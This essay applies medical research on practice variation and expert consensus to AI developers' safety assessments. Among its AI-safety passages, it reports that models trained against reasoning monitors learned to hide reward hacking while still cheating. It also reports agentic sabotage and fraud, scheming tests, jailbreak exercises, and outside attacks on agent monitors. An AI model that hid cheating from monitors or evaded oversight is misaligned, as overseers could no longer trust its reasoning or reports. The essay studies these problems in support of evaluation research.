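Each group of doctors chose nearly half of the children it saw for surgery. If the doctors had shared a standard and applied it with few mistakes, the second group would have found hardly any children who needed surgery. Tossing a slightly unfair coin for each child would have given almost the same figures. Wennberg, quoted in Safer Healthcare Ireland (2011), wrote that with more rounds, doctors would probably have recommended surgery for virtually every child. At 45 percent a round, four more rounds would have left about six of the 65 children without a recommendation.

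But the doctors may not have chosen at random. They may have compared the children with one another and picked the worse half of each group, which would also mean they had no fixed standard. The association repeated the examinations to find children whose need other doctors had missed, and this may have encouraged the later doctors to find some. It also re-examined only the children whom doctors had passed, so the figures don't show how many of the 174 from the first round a second doctor would have passed.

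White and Nanan blame a rule of thumb that it is worse to dismiss a sick patient than to treat a healthy one. They cite a study of 14,867 X-ray films for tuberculosis, in which readers wrongly called 1,216 films positive and missed only 24 active cases. Such a rule can explain why doctors in New York recommended so many operations, but not why they chose different children, because doctors who followed the same rule and saw the same signs would have chosen the same ones.

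### Skill and the threshold for acting

Assessors can disagree because some read a case more accurately than others, or because some need to be surer before they act. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2021) separates these two causes for radiologists diagnosing pneumonia. In the paper, "skill" is how accurately a radiologist reads cases, and the "threshold" is how strongly a radiologist must suspect pneumonia before diagnosing it.

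Suppose three radiologists each see 1,000 similar patients, of whom 100 have pneumonia.

| Radiologist | Diagnoses | Correct diagnoses | False alarms | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adler | 110 | 90 | 20 | 10 |
| Bose | 170 | 97 | 73 | 3 |
| Cruz | 170 | 80 | 90 | 20 |

Adler and Bose are equally skilled, but Bose diagnoses pneumonia on fainter signs, and so finds seven more sick patients than Adler but also raises 53 more false alarms. Which of them is right depends on how much worse a missed pneumonia is than a needless course of antibiotics, and more research on reading X-rays would not settle that. Cruz makes as many diagnoses as Bose, so the two would seem to practise alike if we compared only the number of diagnoses, but Cruz is less skilled and has both more false alarms and more missed cases.

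If radiologists differed only in their thresholds, those who made more diagnoses would miss fewer cases, as Bose does compared with Adler. Chan and colleagues tested this on 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration. The radiologists read different films, but who read each one depended largely on who was available when the patient arrived, so their patients were similar on average. They counted a miss when a patient went home without a diagnosis and came back with pneumonia within ten days.

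A radiologist at the 10th percentile diagnosed pneumonia in 8.9 percent of patients, and one at the 90th percentile in 12.3 percent. Miss rates ranged from 0.2 percent at the 10th percentile to 1.8 percent at the 90th. Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases, which differences in threshold alone cannot explain. Chan and colleagues estimate that differences in skill account for 39 percent of the variation in diagnosis rates and 78 percent of the variation in miss rates. They also estimate that radiologists, on average, treat a miss as 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm. Less skilled radiologists therefore have good reason to diagnose more freely, and forcing everyone to the same rate could harm patients.

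These results complicate Wennberg's argument. Radiologists who were older or read more chest X-rays were more accurate, so some of the skill that weaker readers lacked already existed in the profession. Differences in accuracy on the same evidence can therefore come from uneven skill as well as from gaps in the field's knowledge.

The method also depends on finding out later who was ill. AI developers rarely learn whether a release they approved was dangerous, so a study of them has to ask assessors directly how likely they think harm is and how much risk they would accept.

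### Noise audits

In a noise audit, a company has many employees judge the same cases separately to see how much their judgments differ. *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016) describes an accidental version at a financial firm, where a customer sent the same application to two offices. The offices returned very different quotes, although their employees were supposed to follow the same guidelines.

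The usual measure of inconsistency is the difference between two people's figures divided by their average. If one person sets a price of $200 and another $400, the result is 200 ÷ 300, or 67 percent. The researcher then averages the results over all pairs. As the blogger Collins points out, nobody has to know the right answer to measure inconsistency this way.

According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, the median difference between underwriters (who set prices) judging the same case at one insurance company was 55 percent, and the median difference between claims adjusters was 43 percent. When Kahneman and two co-authors asked 828 executives from various industries how much expert judgements would vary, the median guess was 10 percent.

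Underwriters at one firm are supposed to be interchangeable, so a large difference between their judgments is a fault. Two AI developers, however, could reach opposite decisions about a model because they accept different amounts of risk. A noise audit of developers therefore needs several people from each company, so that researchers can compare disagreement between colleagues with disagreement between companies.

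### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

Developers came closest to such an audit in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests*, Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The companies ran the tests in June and early July and published their results together on 27 August. They mainly examined how the models tend to behave, such as whether they flatter users, help with misuse or try to avoid being shut down. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models so that the tests could run.

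The companies agreed on a good deal. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that neither found a model that seemed seriously misaligned. Both found that models which reason before answering generally resisted jailbreaks better. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that Anthropic judged o3 to be better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4. OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were slightly better than o3 at obeying a developer's instructions when a user's requests conflicted with them. The last two findings are more credible because each company rated a rival's model above its own.

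The clearest disagreement was between OpenAI's grading software and its staff. In one jailbreak test, OpenAI asked each model 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways, and software graded the answers. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff then read many of the apparent failures and concluded that most of this gap came from grading errors by the software. In one case, a landlord who disliked babies, old people and people with disabilities asked what to tell prospective tenants. The software passed Claude Sonnet 4, which refused outright, but failed Claude Opus 4, which advised the landlord to use lawful criteria such as income and credit history.

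Test settings also changed the results. On tests of scheming, or deceptive behaviour in pursuit of a goal, Claude Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on than off. On another test, in which the models acted as a maths tutor and had to resist students' pleas for the answer, Claude Sonnet 4 without reasoning did better than Claude Opus 4 with it. A company that ran only one setting could have ranked the two models differently.

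On questions designed to provoke false statements, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time, whereas o3 and o4-mini refused less and made more errors. Which company's models did better depends partly on how many refusals an assessor would accept to avoid one false answer. This is a choice of threshold, like the choice between Adler and Bose. But it isn't the whole explanation, because the Claude models were often wrong even when they answered.

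OpenAI warned that the exchange was not an exact comparison. In one test, it replayed conversations that people had devised to exploit weaknesses in OpenAI's own models. The Claude models did well, but they may have had other weaknesses that those conversations did not test. Anthropic similarly wrote that there are an "enormous number of degrees of freedom" in designing such tests.

The main limit of the exchange for studying disagreement is that the two companies used different tests. If their findings differ, readers can't tell whether they would have judged the same answers differently. The exchange also didn't require either company to decide whether it would have released the other's model.

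The companies do not appear to have published a second exchange. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, July 2026) describes models from across the industry that sabotaged code or assisted fraud while working as autonomous agents. The team included researchers from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. Having one team test many models is a good way to compare the models, but it does not show how much assessors differ.

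### Joint tests by government institutes

Government institutes have tried to develop tests that several countries can run in the same way. They work through what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. One joint exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The next, which the network published in July 2025, covered agents, meaning AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* explains that it dealt with leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks, and was meant to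 bring the institutes' methods closer together.

The results depended partly on who marked them. Drawing on the exercise with agents, the Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026) warns that automated and human markers may be inconsistent because they judge a task and its context differently. Suppose an agent has to send a manager the team's holiday dates, and attaches a spreadsheet that also lists sick leave. One marker may call this a leak, while another may think the manager is entitled to see the sick leave, so the measured rate of leaks depends on the marker as well as the agent.

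The Singaporean and Korean institutes followed this with their own exercise, described in January 2026. They gave agents routine customer service and personnel tasks, with no attacker involved, and checked both whether the agents completed the tasks and whether they leaked data. All these exercises were meant to improve the tests. But they would provide a noise audit if each institute scored the same recordings of agents at work without seeing the others' scores, then published its own.

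### Developers and outside evaluators

A developer and an outside evaluator may reach different conclusions about the same model because they test it differently. For example, on the virology questions, o3 only matched o1 in OpenAI's format but beat it in the harder format that the test's makers used.

In other cases, outsiders have found faults that a developer had missed. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported a similar result at OpenAI, where one of its employees had worked with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. These cases resemble those of the patients who came back with pneumonia, because a working attack proves that someone overlooked something. They are better evidence of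 differences in skill or effort than of honest disagreement.

Anthropic came close to giving the same case to different assessors in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) assessed whether the company's models might act against human intentions in ways that contribute to a catastrophe, and judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with one review by other members of its staff and another by METR. METR has since reviewed several more of the company's risk reports, including two sections of the one from August 2026. But reviewers asked to check an argument know the company's conclusion before they form their own, and may be drawn towards it. With only one outside reviewer, it is also impossible to tell how much outside reviewers would differ from one another.

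### A case-file study

A better test would be to send one file to many assessors and have them answer separately. Heron, the invented model, would be a good subject because no company has a stake in it and the file would contain no trade secrets. The assessors could be five safety staff from each of six developers and five people from each of six outside groups, such as government institutes and non-profit testers. If each of these 60 people spent three hours on the file, the study would need 180 hours of their time.

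The organiser should choose the outside groups, and the participants should disclose any payments from developers. Brundage and colleagues recommend similar rules for audits, partly to stop companies from seeking out favourable auditors.

Each assessor would work through five steps:

1. **Choose the tests.** The assessor reads a description of Heron and the planned release, and writes down which tests to run, with what tools and how many attempts. This has to come before the results, because a fixed file would otherwise hide disagreement about elicitation.
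2. **Read the results.** Everyone receives the same file. It gives Heron's scores of 48 and 71 percent, the warning line at 60 percent, the red-teaming results and the details of the filter.
3. **Estimate the danger.** The assessor gives the probability that Heron, without safeguards, could substantially help a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon.
4. **Set a limit.** The assessor gives the highest probability at which releasing Heron to everyone with the filter would still be acceptable.
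5. **Decide.** The options are a general release, a release to vetted customers only, or holding Heron back for more tests. The assessor also gives reasons.

Asking for more tests is a proper answer. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* recommends a test only when the probability of disease lies between two thresholds. Doctors should withhold treatment below the lower threshold and treat without further testing above the upper one.

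The study needs both the probability and the decision because they may vary by different amounts. According to teaching material from UCSF, a medical university in San Francisco, doctors give widely different probabilities for the same written case, and asking for a decision instead may reduce the inconsistency. Assessors should also receive a short file on a much weaker model that everyone ought to be willing to release. Their answers would provide a baseline, as hip fractures did in Wennberg's work.

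The main measure is the share of pairs of assessors who make different decisions. Suppose that, of 60 assessors, 30 choose a general release, 20 choose a restricted release and 10 choose more tests. Then 1,100 of the 1,770 pairs disagree, or 62 percent. With 60 assessors and three options, the share cannot exceed 68 percent.

The margin of error would be about 6 percentage points if all 60 people answered independently. But colleagues often think alike. If their answers had a correlation of 0.5, the 60 assessors would provide only as much information as 20 independent ones, and the margin would be about 11 points. That is precise enough to distinguish broad agreement from wide disagreement, but not to rank companies.

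The probabilities and limits help to explain the decisions. Suppose two assessors both put the danger at 30 percent, but one would accept up to 40 percent and the other only 5. They read the evidence the same way but differ in how much risk they accept. A third assessor, who shares the 5 percent limit but puts the danger at 2 percent, differs from the second only in how they read the evidence. To separate the two causes for the whole group, researchers can replace everyone's limit with the median limit and work out who would then choose a general release. Any remaining disagreement comes from different readings of the evidence.

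| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Similar probabilities and similar decisions | The assessors share a way of reading this evidence, so differences in the public records probably have other causes |
| Similar probabilities but different decisions | They accept different amounts of risk, and better tests would not bring them together |
| Different probabilities, even among colleagues | They have no shared standard for reading the evidence, as in the tonsil study |
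| Similar probabilities among colleagues but not between companies | Each company has its own way of reading the evidence, and the written reasons may show whether it rests on research or habit |
| Different decisions about the weak model too | The instructions are unclear, or some assessors would object to almost any release |

Different probabilities would not prove that knowledge is missing, because some assessors may be more skilled than others, as some radiologists are. Answers about Heron can't show who is more skilled, because Heron is an invented model with no true level of danger. The study could add 20 short questions about real, older models with their names removed. For each one, assessors would read the developer's published results and predict what an outside tester later found.

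With 60 assessors, a few would do well by luck, so researchers should check whether those who do well on ten questions also do well on the other ten. If they do, some people already know how to read such evidence and others could learn from them. If nobody predicts better than a simple rule, such as assuming the outsider found what the developer found, the profession probably lacks this knowledge.

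The assessors would not face launch deadlines or competition from rivals, which helps to isolate what they believe about the evidence, but their companies might still decide differently under pressure. Developers may also be reluctant to take part. Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that many organisations with a noise problem don't want to look at it, partly "because it makes people look bad". Publishing each company's results under a code letter would reduce that risk and still let researchers compare disagreement within companies with disagreement between them.

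## Why agreement among developers is weak evidence

Even if missing knowledge makes practitioners differ, uniform practice is only weak evidence that they know what works. Agreement sometimes does reflect knowledge, as when doctors correctly agree that hip fractures need hospital care. AI developers also agree on a good deal. Of the twelve safety frameworks that METR compared, six contain all nine of the elements it looked for.

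Agreement among developers would show that knowledge is settled only if unsettled knowledge always made them differ. Microsoft, whose framework is one of the six, defends its qualitative thresholds partly by citing the "nascent and evolving understanding" of how to assess such risks. So a company can adopt every common element while admitting that the underlying science is unsettled.

### When twelve opinions count as two

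The classic argument for trusting agreement is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people, n, vote on a yes-or-no question. Each is right with probability p, and their votes are independent. The probability that the majority is right is:

P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = (n + 1) ÷ 2 to k = n

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. If p is above 0.5, P rises toward 1 as the group grows. When each voter is right 60 percent of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 65 percent of the time, in a group of eleven 75 percent, and in a group of 101 about 98 percent. If p is below 0.5, a larger group's majority is less likely to be right.

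Independence here means that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call this premise "notoriously violated". From weaker premises, they prove that large groups are more likely to be right than small ones but can still be wrong at any size.

Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argues that we can't have good grounds for assuming both competence and independence. For example, experts who answer many questions may be right more often than not overall, but a misleading question will fool many of them at once, so their mistakes come in clusters. If we consider only one question, their mistakes may be independent, but the question could be a misleading one, on which most experts are wrong.

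A standard formula from statistics gives the number of independent opinions that a group of correlated ones is worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two opinions. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each opinion has variance σ², the average of n independent opinions has variance σ² ÷ n. Correlation multiplies this variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The effective number is how many independent opinions would give an equally uncertain average. For twelve developers with a correlation of 0.5, it is 12 ÷ 6.5, or about 1.85.

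| Correlation between opinions | What twelve developers count as | The most that any number could count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 3.2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.85 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Unanimity can be even weaker evidence. Suppose twelve developers all copy the same source on half of all yes-or-no questions and decide independently on the other half. The source is right 60 percent of the time, and so is each developer when deciding independently. The correlation between any two developers' answers is then 0.5. When all twelve agree, they are right only 60 percent of the time, the same as a single developer. If they always decided independently, their unanimous answers would be right 99 percent of the time. But complete agreement is a sign of copying, because twelve independent developers would very rarely all agree.

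The figure of 0.5 is only an illustration. Nobody has measured the correlation between developers' mistakes, which would require knowing the right answers. But the history of medicine shows that whole professions can make the same mistake, and the history of safety frameworks shows how much developers have in common.

### Uniform and wrong in medicine

For much of the twentieth century, most American surgeons treated breast cancer with the radical mastectomy, which William Halsted had developed in the 1880s. They removed the breast, the chest muscles beneath it and the lymph nodes in the armpit, on the theory that cancer spreads outwards step by step. In 1971 Bernard Fisher and colleagues began a trial that randomly assigned 1,665 women to this operation or to less extensive treatment. After 25 years, survival did not differ significantly between the groups.

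A study of practice variation among American surgeons in 1950 would have found little disagreement about radical mastectomy. A comparison with Britain would have revealed more, because Geoffrey Keynes, a London surgeon, had treated breast cancer with radium and limited surgery since the 1920s. Practice also became less uniform as knowledge improved. Once trials showed that women lived about as long with smaller operations, surgeons and patients had a real choice, and Wennberg found large regional differences in what they chose.

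In the 1980s, doctors widely prescribed encainide and flecainide to suppress extra heartbeats, because people who have them after a heart attack are more likely to die. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared the drugs with a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo (Echt et al., 1991). The doctors had all relied on the suppression of extra heartbeats as a plausible stand-in for survival. Developers take a similar risk when they use scores on written questions as a stand-in for the harm a model could do.

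To find out how often such reversals happen, researchers have searched medical journals for trials in which an established practice did no better than an earlier or lesser alternative. *A Decade of Reversal* (Prasad and colleagues, 2013) was one such search, and *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* covers leading cancer journals. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found 396 reversals among 3,017 randomised trials, or 13 percent. The share is 24 percent without the 1,373 trials of new practices, which can't be reversed.

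| Count | Studies of established practices | Reversals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues, one journal, 2001–2010 | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues, three journals, 2003–2017 | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 495 | 64 | 13% |

These shares do not mean that between an eighth and two-fifths of medicine is wrong, because researchers are more likely to run a trial of a practice they already doubt, and journals may prefer surprising results. Systematic reviews confirmed only 209 of the 396 reversals that Herrera-Perez and colleagues found, and most of the others had inconclusive reviews or none. Established practices are also not always uniform.

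Some of the reversals overturned agreement between professional bodies. The American and British colleges of obstetricians both supported prompt delivery for women whose waters had broken after 34 weeks of pregnancy but before labour began. A trial found that waiting did not significantly increase infections in the babies and that babies whose mothers waited had less trouble breathing. Both colleges had the same reasonable fear of infection, so the second college's support added little evidence to the first's.

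### Miller's three conditions

The philosopher Boaz Miller argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that outsiders who cannot check an answer themselves may treat expert consensus as a sign of knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation for the agreement. The other possible explanations are that the experts were lucky, that something misled them all, or that they agreed for reasons unrelated to the truth.

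Miller's example of a misled profession is medicine, where the belief that excess acid causes stomach ulcers lasted about 30 years from the mid-1950s. One cause was that a 1954 paper by a prominent scientist seemed to refute the rival theory that bacteria were responsible. Accepted physiology also suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. And drug companies had little interest in a one-off cure with antibiotics when they could sell patients antacids for years. These influences were largely separate but all favoured the same wrong answer, so different biases don't necessarily cancel out.

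Miller sets three conditions, which a consensus can meet to varying degrees. The first, social calibration, requires the experts to mean the same thing by their terms and to share standards of evidence. Miller's counterexample is a 1994 United Nations agreement on population policy, which left terms such as "family planning" open to interpretation so that groups with different views could all accept it.

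Developers only partly meet this condition. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include measures against misuse, but the companies address different kinds. G42 lists biological threats and cyberattacks. Cohere lists malware and child sexual exploitation, and also covers outputs that lead to illegal discrimination.

Agreement on broad practices also predates the frameworks. In spring 2023, before any developer had published one, Jonas Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 possible safety practices. Of the 92 people they invited, 51 replied. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reports that 98 percent of respondents at least somewhat agreed that leading developers should test for dangerous capabilities, red-team their models and commission outside audits. Three years later, developers still differed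 over how to run such tests, and the Future of Life Institute found that almost no company had its safety evaluations independently reviewed. The survey shows what these experts thought developers should do at a time when developers had little experience of doing it.

Miller's second condition is apparent consilience of evidence, meaning that different kinds of evidence all seem to support the same conclusion. Shared tests make this condition harder to meet. Four of the five developers that published biological risk results for their 2026 flagships used virology questions from SecureBio. Using the same source makes their results easier to compare, but a flaw in the questions could mislead all four.

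Developers come closer to meeting this condition in their assessments of automated AI research. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all reached the same reassuring conclusion, but from different types of evidence. That variety may reflect missing knowledge, but it also makes the shared conclusion more credible than if all four had used the same test.

The third condition is social diversity. Miller imagines a consensus, supported by many kinds of studies, that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer. If we learned that tobacco companies had funded all the studies, we would stop trusting the consensus even if we could find no fault in any of them. A trustworthy consensus would have to include researchers without such funding.

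Agreement among AI developers is weak evidence partly because they have similar backgrounds and incentives. Nine of the twelve companies with frameworks are American or have an American parent, and all twelve have a commercial interest in AI. The four companies that assessed automated AI research all concluded that they had not crossed the threshold, and all stood to benefit from that conclusion because crossing it would have required more safeguards. Outside testers could add diversity, but the Future of Life Institute notes that developers pay some of them, including testers of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models.

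According to Miller, in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, the philosopher Jacob Stegenga disputes the third condition. He holds that rigorous methods for weighing evidence can replace diversity, and that too much diversity can be a hindrance. This approach requires experts to consider all the available evidence. Outsiders can't check whether developers do this while much of the evidence is confidential, so for now they have to rely more on who agrees and what those people stand to gain.

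### Why companies come to resemble one another

*The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, describes three ways organisations in the same field become similar. None of them requires the shared practice to work better than the alternatives.

Coercion, the first route, comes from governments and other organisations a company depends on. In May 2024 sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and four more have since joined them, according to METR. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies, and by December 2025 there were twelve. The Seoul promise was voluntary, but companies made it in front of governments that could regulate them. California's disclosure law now requires large developers to explain how they define and assess thresholds, and the European Code of Practice asks for measurable levels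 of risk. A developer that adopts thresholds today may therefore be doing so only to follow the rules.

Imitation is a second route to agreement. DiMaggio and Powell argued that organisations copy others most when they are unsure what to do, because copying a respected organisation takes little effort and is easy to defend. Missing knowledge can then produce uniform practice as well as variation, which complicates Wennberg's argument. Westert and Groenewegen's work on doctors fits both patterns, because doctors practise alike within a place but differently between places.

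AI safety frameworks have a common origin, which makes imitation likely. METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and the first company policy appeared that September. Some of the later wording is also similar. Google DeepMind has "Critical Capability Levels" and Amazon has "Critical Capability Thresholds". Microsoft grades risks as low, medium, high or critical, as OpenAI did in its first framework. But computer security specialists have long graded software flaws on the same four-step scale, so Microsoft and OpenAI could each have taken it from there. A researcher would need drafts, interviews or an unusual shared feature to establish copying.

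Shared professional norms are a third reason developers may agree. People who have the same training, attend the same meetings and move between the same employers bring similar ideas to their work. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, for example. The UK AI Security Institute and METR have each examined work at OpenAI and Anthropic, and advice from a common evaluator can make two companies' practices more alike. Even if the advice is good, the companies' agreement then reflects one evaluator's opinion.

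Developers may also have followed one another in choosing which dangers to test for. METR finds that biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research are the most common dangers in the frameworks, while only some companies cover persuasion or models that copy themselves. A member of the Future of Life Institute's panel complained of an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and of too little discussion of how developers choose the risks. If later frameworks took their list of dangers from earlier ones, the number of companies that use the list is weak evidence that it is complete.

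### Weaker promises to pause

Competition can also push companies towards the same practice. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. One member of its panel wrote that Anthropic had replaced its commitment to pause unilaterally with one to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. The Institute said Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

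According to METR, all four companies were among the eight whose policies in December 2025 included conditions for halting development, and Meta said plainly in its policy that it would stop. Competitors were already a consideration in some of these policies before 2026. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a similar clause.

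A company that pauses alone gives up revenue and lets its rivals move ahead, while the danger from their models remains. It might therefore prefer that everyone pause, yet refuse to go first. The companies' public statements fit this. The Future of Life Institute reports that in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But each made its support conditional on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms that all could verify.

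The companies may also have concluded from experience that a pause by one company does little to reduce the total risk, which would be a fair reason to change the promise. But this is a judgement about how rivals behave. If the companies had instead learned that their models were less dangerous than they had feared, they would not have needed to mention competitors. Someone who read only the newest policies could mistake four companies' response to the same commercial pressure for a shared discovery about safety.

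Weaker promises do not necessarily mean that companies will never pause, as OpenAI's pause over Astra in August 2026 shows.

### A consensus with experiments behind it

Agreement between developers is much better evidence when each has tested the same claim separately. One example is the reluctance of OpenAI and Google to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it, often with the help of other software, to catch misbehaviour. In training, a model may learn to "reward hack", or earn a high score through a shortcut without doing the task properly. An obvious response is to penalise the model when its reasoning openly mentions the shortcut, but this could teach it to stop mentioning shortcuts and go on taking them.

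In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks while a second model read its reasoning and penalised plans to cheat. The first model learned to keep such plans out of its reasoning but continued to cheat.

Google obtained a similar result by accident, when a penalty for shortcuts reached a model's written reasoning during a small training run. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

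| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with reward hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the model did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving, although its solutions showed more signs of shortcuts. In a comparable run where the grading process could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. Training alone therefore did not stop the model from mentioning shortcuts, which makes it more likely that the penalty did. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

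This agreement meets Miller's conditions better than the agreement between frameworks does. Both companies mean the same thing by a penalty on reasoning, and they got their evidence from different models, one company on purpose and the other by accident. In either case, the penalty could have reduced the cheating itself. The conclusion is also inconvenient for the companies, because a model that never writes about cheating looks better behaved.

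Two experiments are still limited evidence, and Google's run was not part of any model it released. In July 2025 about 40 researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which urged developers to keep reasoning readable. The paper shows that the concern is widespread, but people who sign the same paper have usually discussed it together, so their signatures add less evidence than another experiment would.

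Avoiding the penalty also doesn't guarantee that a model's reasoning is faithful. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the test for it didn't exist yet.

### Questions to ask of a claimed consensus

When a company or a regulator says that all leading developers agree on a practice, these questions help readers judge how strong the agreement is as evidence.

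1. **What exactly do they agree on?** Developers that all promise thorough elicitation may allow one attempt per question or thirty. Ask for the most specific statement that every one of them would accept.
2. **How many separate sources does the agreement have?** If ten companies adapted one template, count the template once. Dates help, because a practice that spread after one company published it may have come from that company.
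3. **Did a law or a joint promise require it?** If so, find out what each company did before.
4. **Do the developers rely on the same test or evaluator?** If they do, look for a result from a different method.
5. **Who agrees without having anything to gain?** The agreement of academics, government testers or a company that would lose money by it is worth more than that of another company that benefits.
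6. **Could people inside the companies disagree openly?** In 1956 American geneticists published a report on atomic radiation that concealed major disagreements about safe doses. Miller reports that they feared losing authority to physicists and doubted that the public could cope with uncertainty. The Future of Life Institute criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which could keep disagreement there out of public view.
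7. **Has anyone run a test that could have proved them wrong?** For radical mastectomy, nobody had done so on a large scale until 1971. For penalties on written reasoning, OpenAI did so on purpose and Google by accident.

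## Turning a measured difference into a research question

Surgeons had agreed about radical mastectomy, and a trial showed that they were wrong. Wennberg wanted the same kind of evidence about treatments doctors already disagreed about. Medical researchers tried several ways to get from recorded differences in practice to an answer, with mixed success.

### What medicine did with its findings

The simplest method was to show doctors their own rates. Morrisville had one of the highest tonsillectomy rates in Vermont. Brownlee reports in *From Pariah to Pioneer* that after the town's physicians saw the figures, they changed how they decided on the operation, and the rate fell from about 60 percent to less than 10 percent. The rate would probably have fallen somewhat anyway, because extreme rates tend to move back towards the average. The operation was also becoming less common nationally. Mahar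 reports that half of American children had it in the 1930s and 1940s, but only a quarter by 1973. Still, neither effect is likely to explain so large a drop in one town.

Feedback has seldom worked as well since, and it could not show whether a rate of 10 percent was better for children than 60. To answer such questions, Wennberg pressed Congress in the mid-1980s to fund research into outcomes, modeled on the work on prostate surgery in Maine. The government began funding Patient Outcomes Research Teams in 1987. These teams brought researchers and doctors together to sort through conflicting studies of a common treatment, and they asked patients how they felt about their symptoms and the side effects of each option. The Maine work also led to "shared decision-making", in which brochures and videos explain the options and the patient helps to choose. This approach suits differences that arise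 because doctors misjudge what patients want.

The next step went badly for the team on back pain. In 1994 it found little solid evidence about when surgery helps, and recommended trying other treatments first. Surgeons sent Congress many letters alleging bias, and a maker of spinal screws sued to stop the guidelines. The House of Representatives voted twice to remove all funding from the agency behind the team. The agency survived with a 21 percent budget cut and a ban on giving Medicare explicit guidance about what to cover. Many back surgeons ignored the guidelines when they appeared.

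Ostrovsky, Haran and Novack (2026) write that researchers have documented unwarranted variation in nearly every field of medicine, and that decades of standardisation have not eliminated it. Elimination is a demanding standard, though, and where trials had settled the question, as with beta-blockers, most eligible patients did come to receive the treatment. AI seemed to promise a remedy for variation because an algorithm would give every clinician the same answer. Trials showed that AI assistance improved clinicians' average performance, but this does not by itself reduce the differences between them.

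### Equipoise

A randomised trial assigns patients to treatments at random, which seems to conflict with a doctor's duty to give each patient the best available care. In *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987), the philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued that a trial is ethical as long as the expert community disagrees about which treatment is better and the trial could end that disagreement. Each doctor may still have a firm opinion. Under a stricter standard, doctors could take part only while they personally found the evidence exactly balanced, so one promising result would end their participation.

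Freedman's definition gives studies of practice variation a practical use. The Maine surgeons who operated early and those who waited were all confident, but their disagreement would justify a trial. A difference in surgery rates is not enough to justify one, because it may reflect only the supply of hospital beds.

Patients can still undermine a trial by switching from their assigned treatment. Mahar describes a trial of surgery for back pain, led by Wennberg's successor James Weinstein, as the largest randomised surgical trial that the US National Institutes of Health had funded. Within three months, only half of the patients with slipped discs who were assigned to surgery had received it, and 30 percent of those assigned to other treatment had also had surgery, which made the treatments harder to compare.

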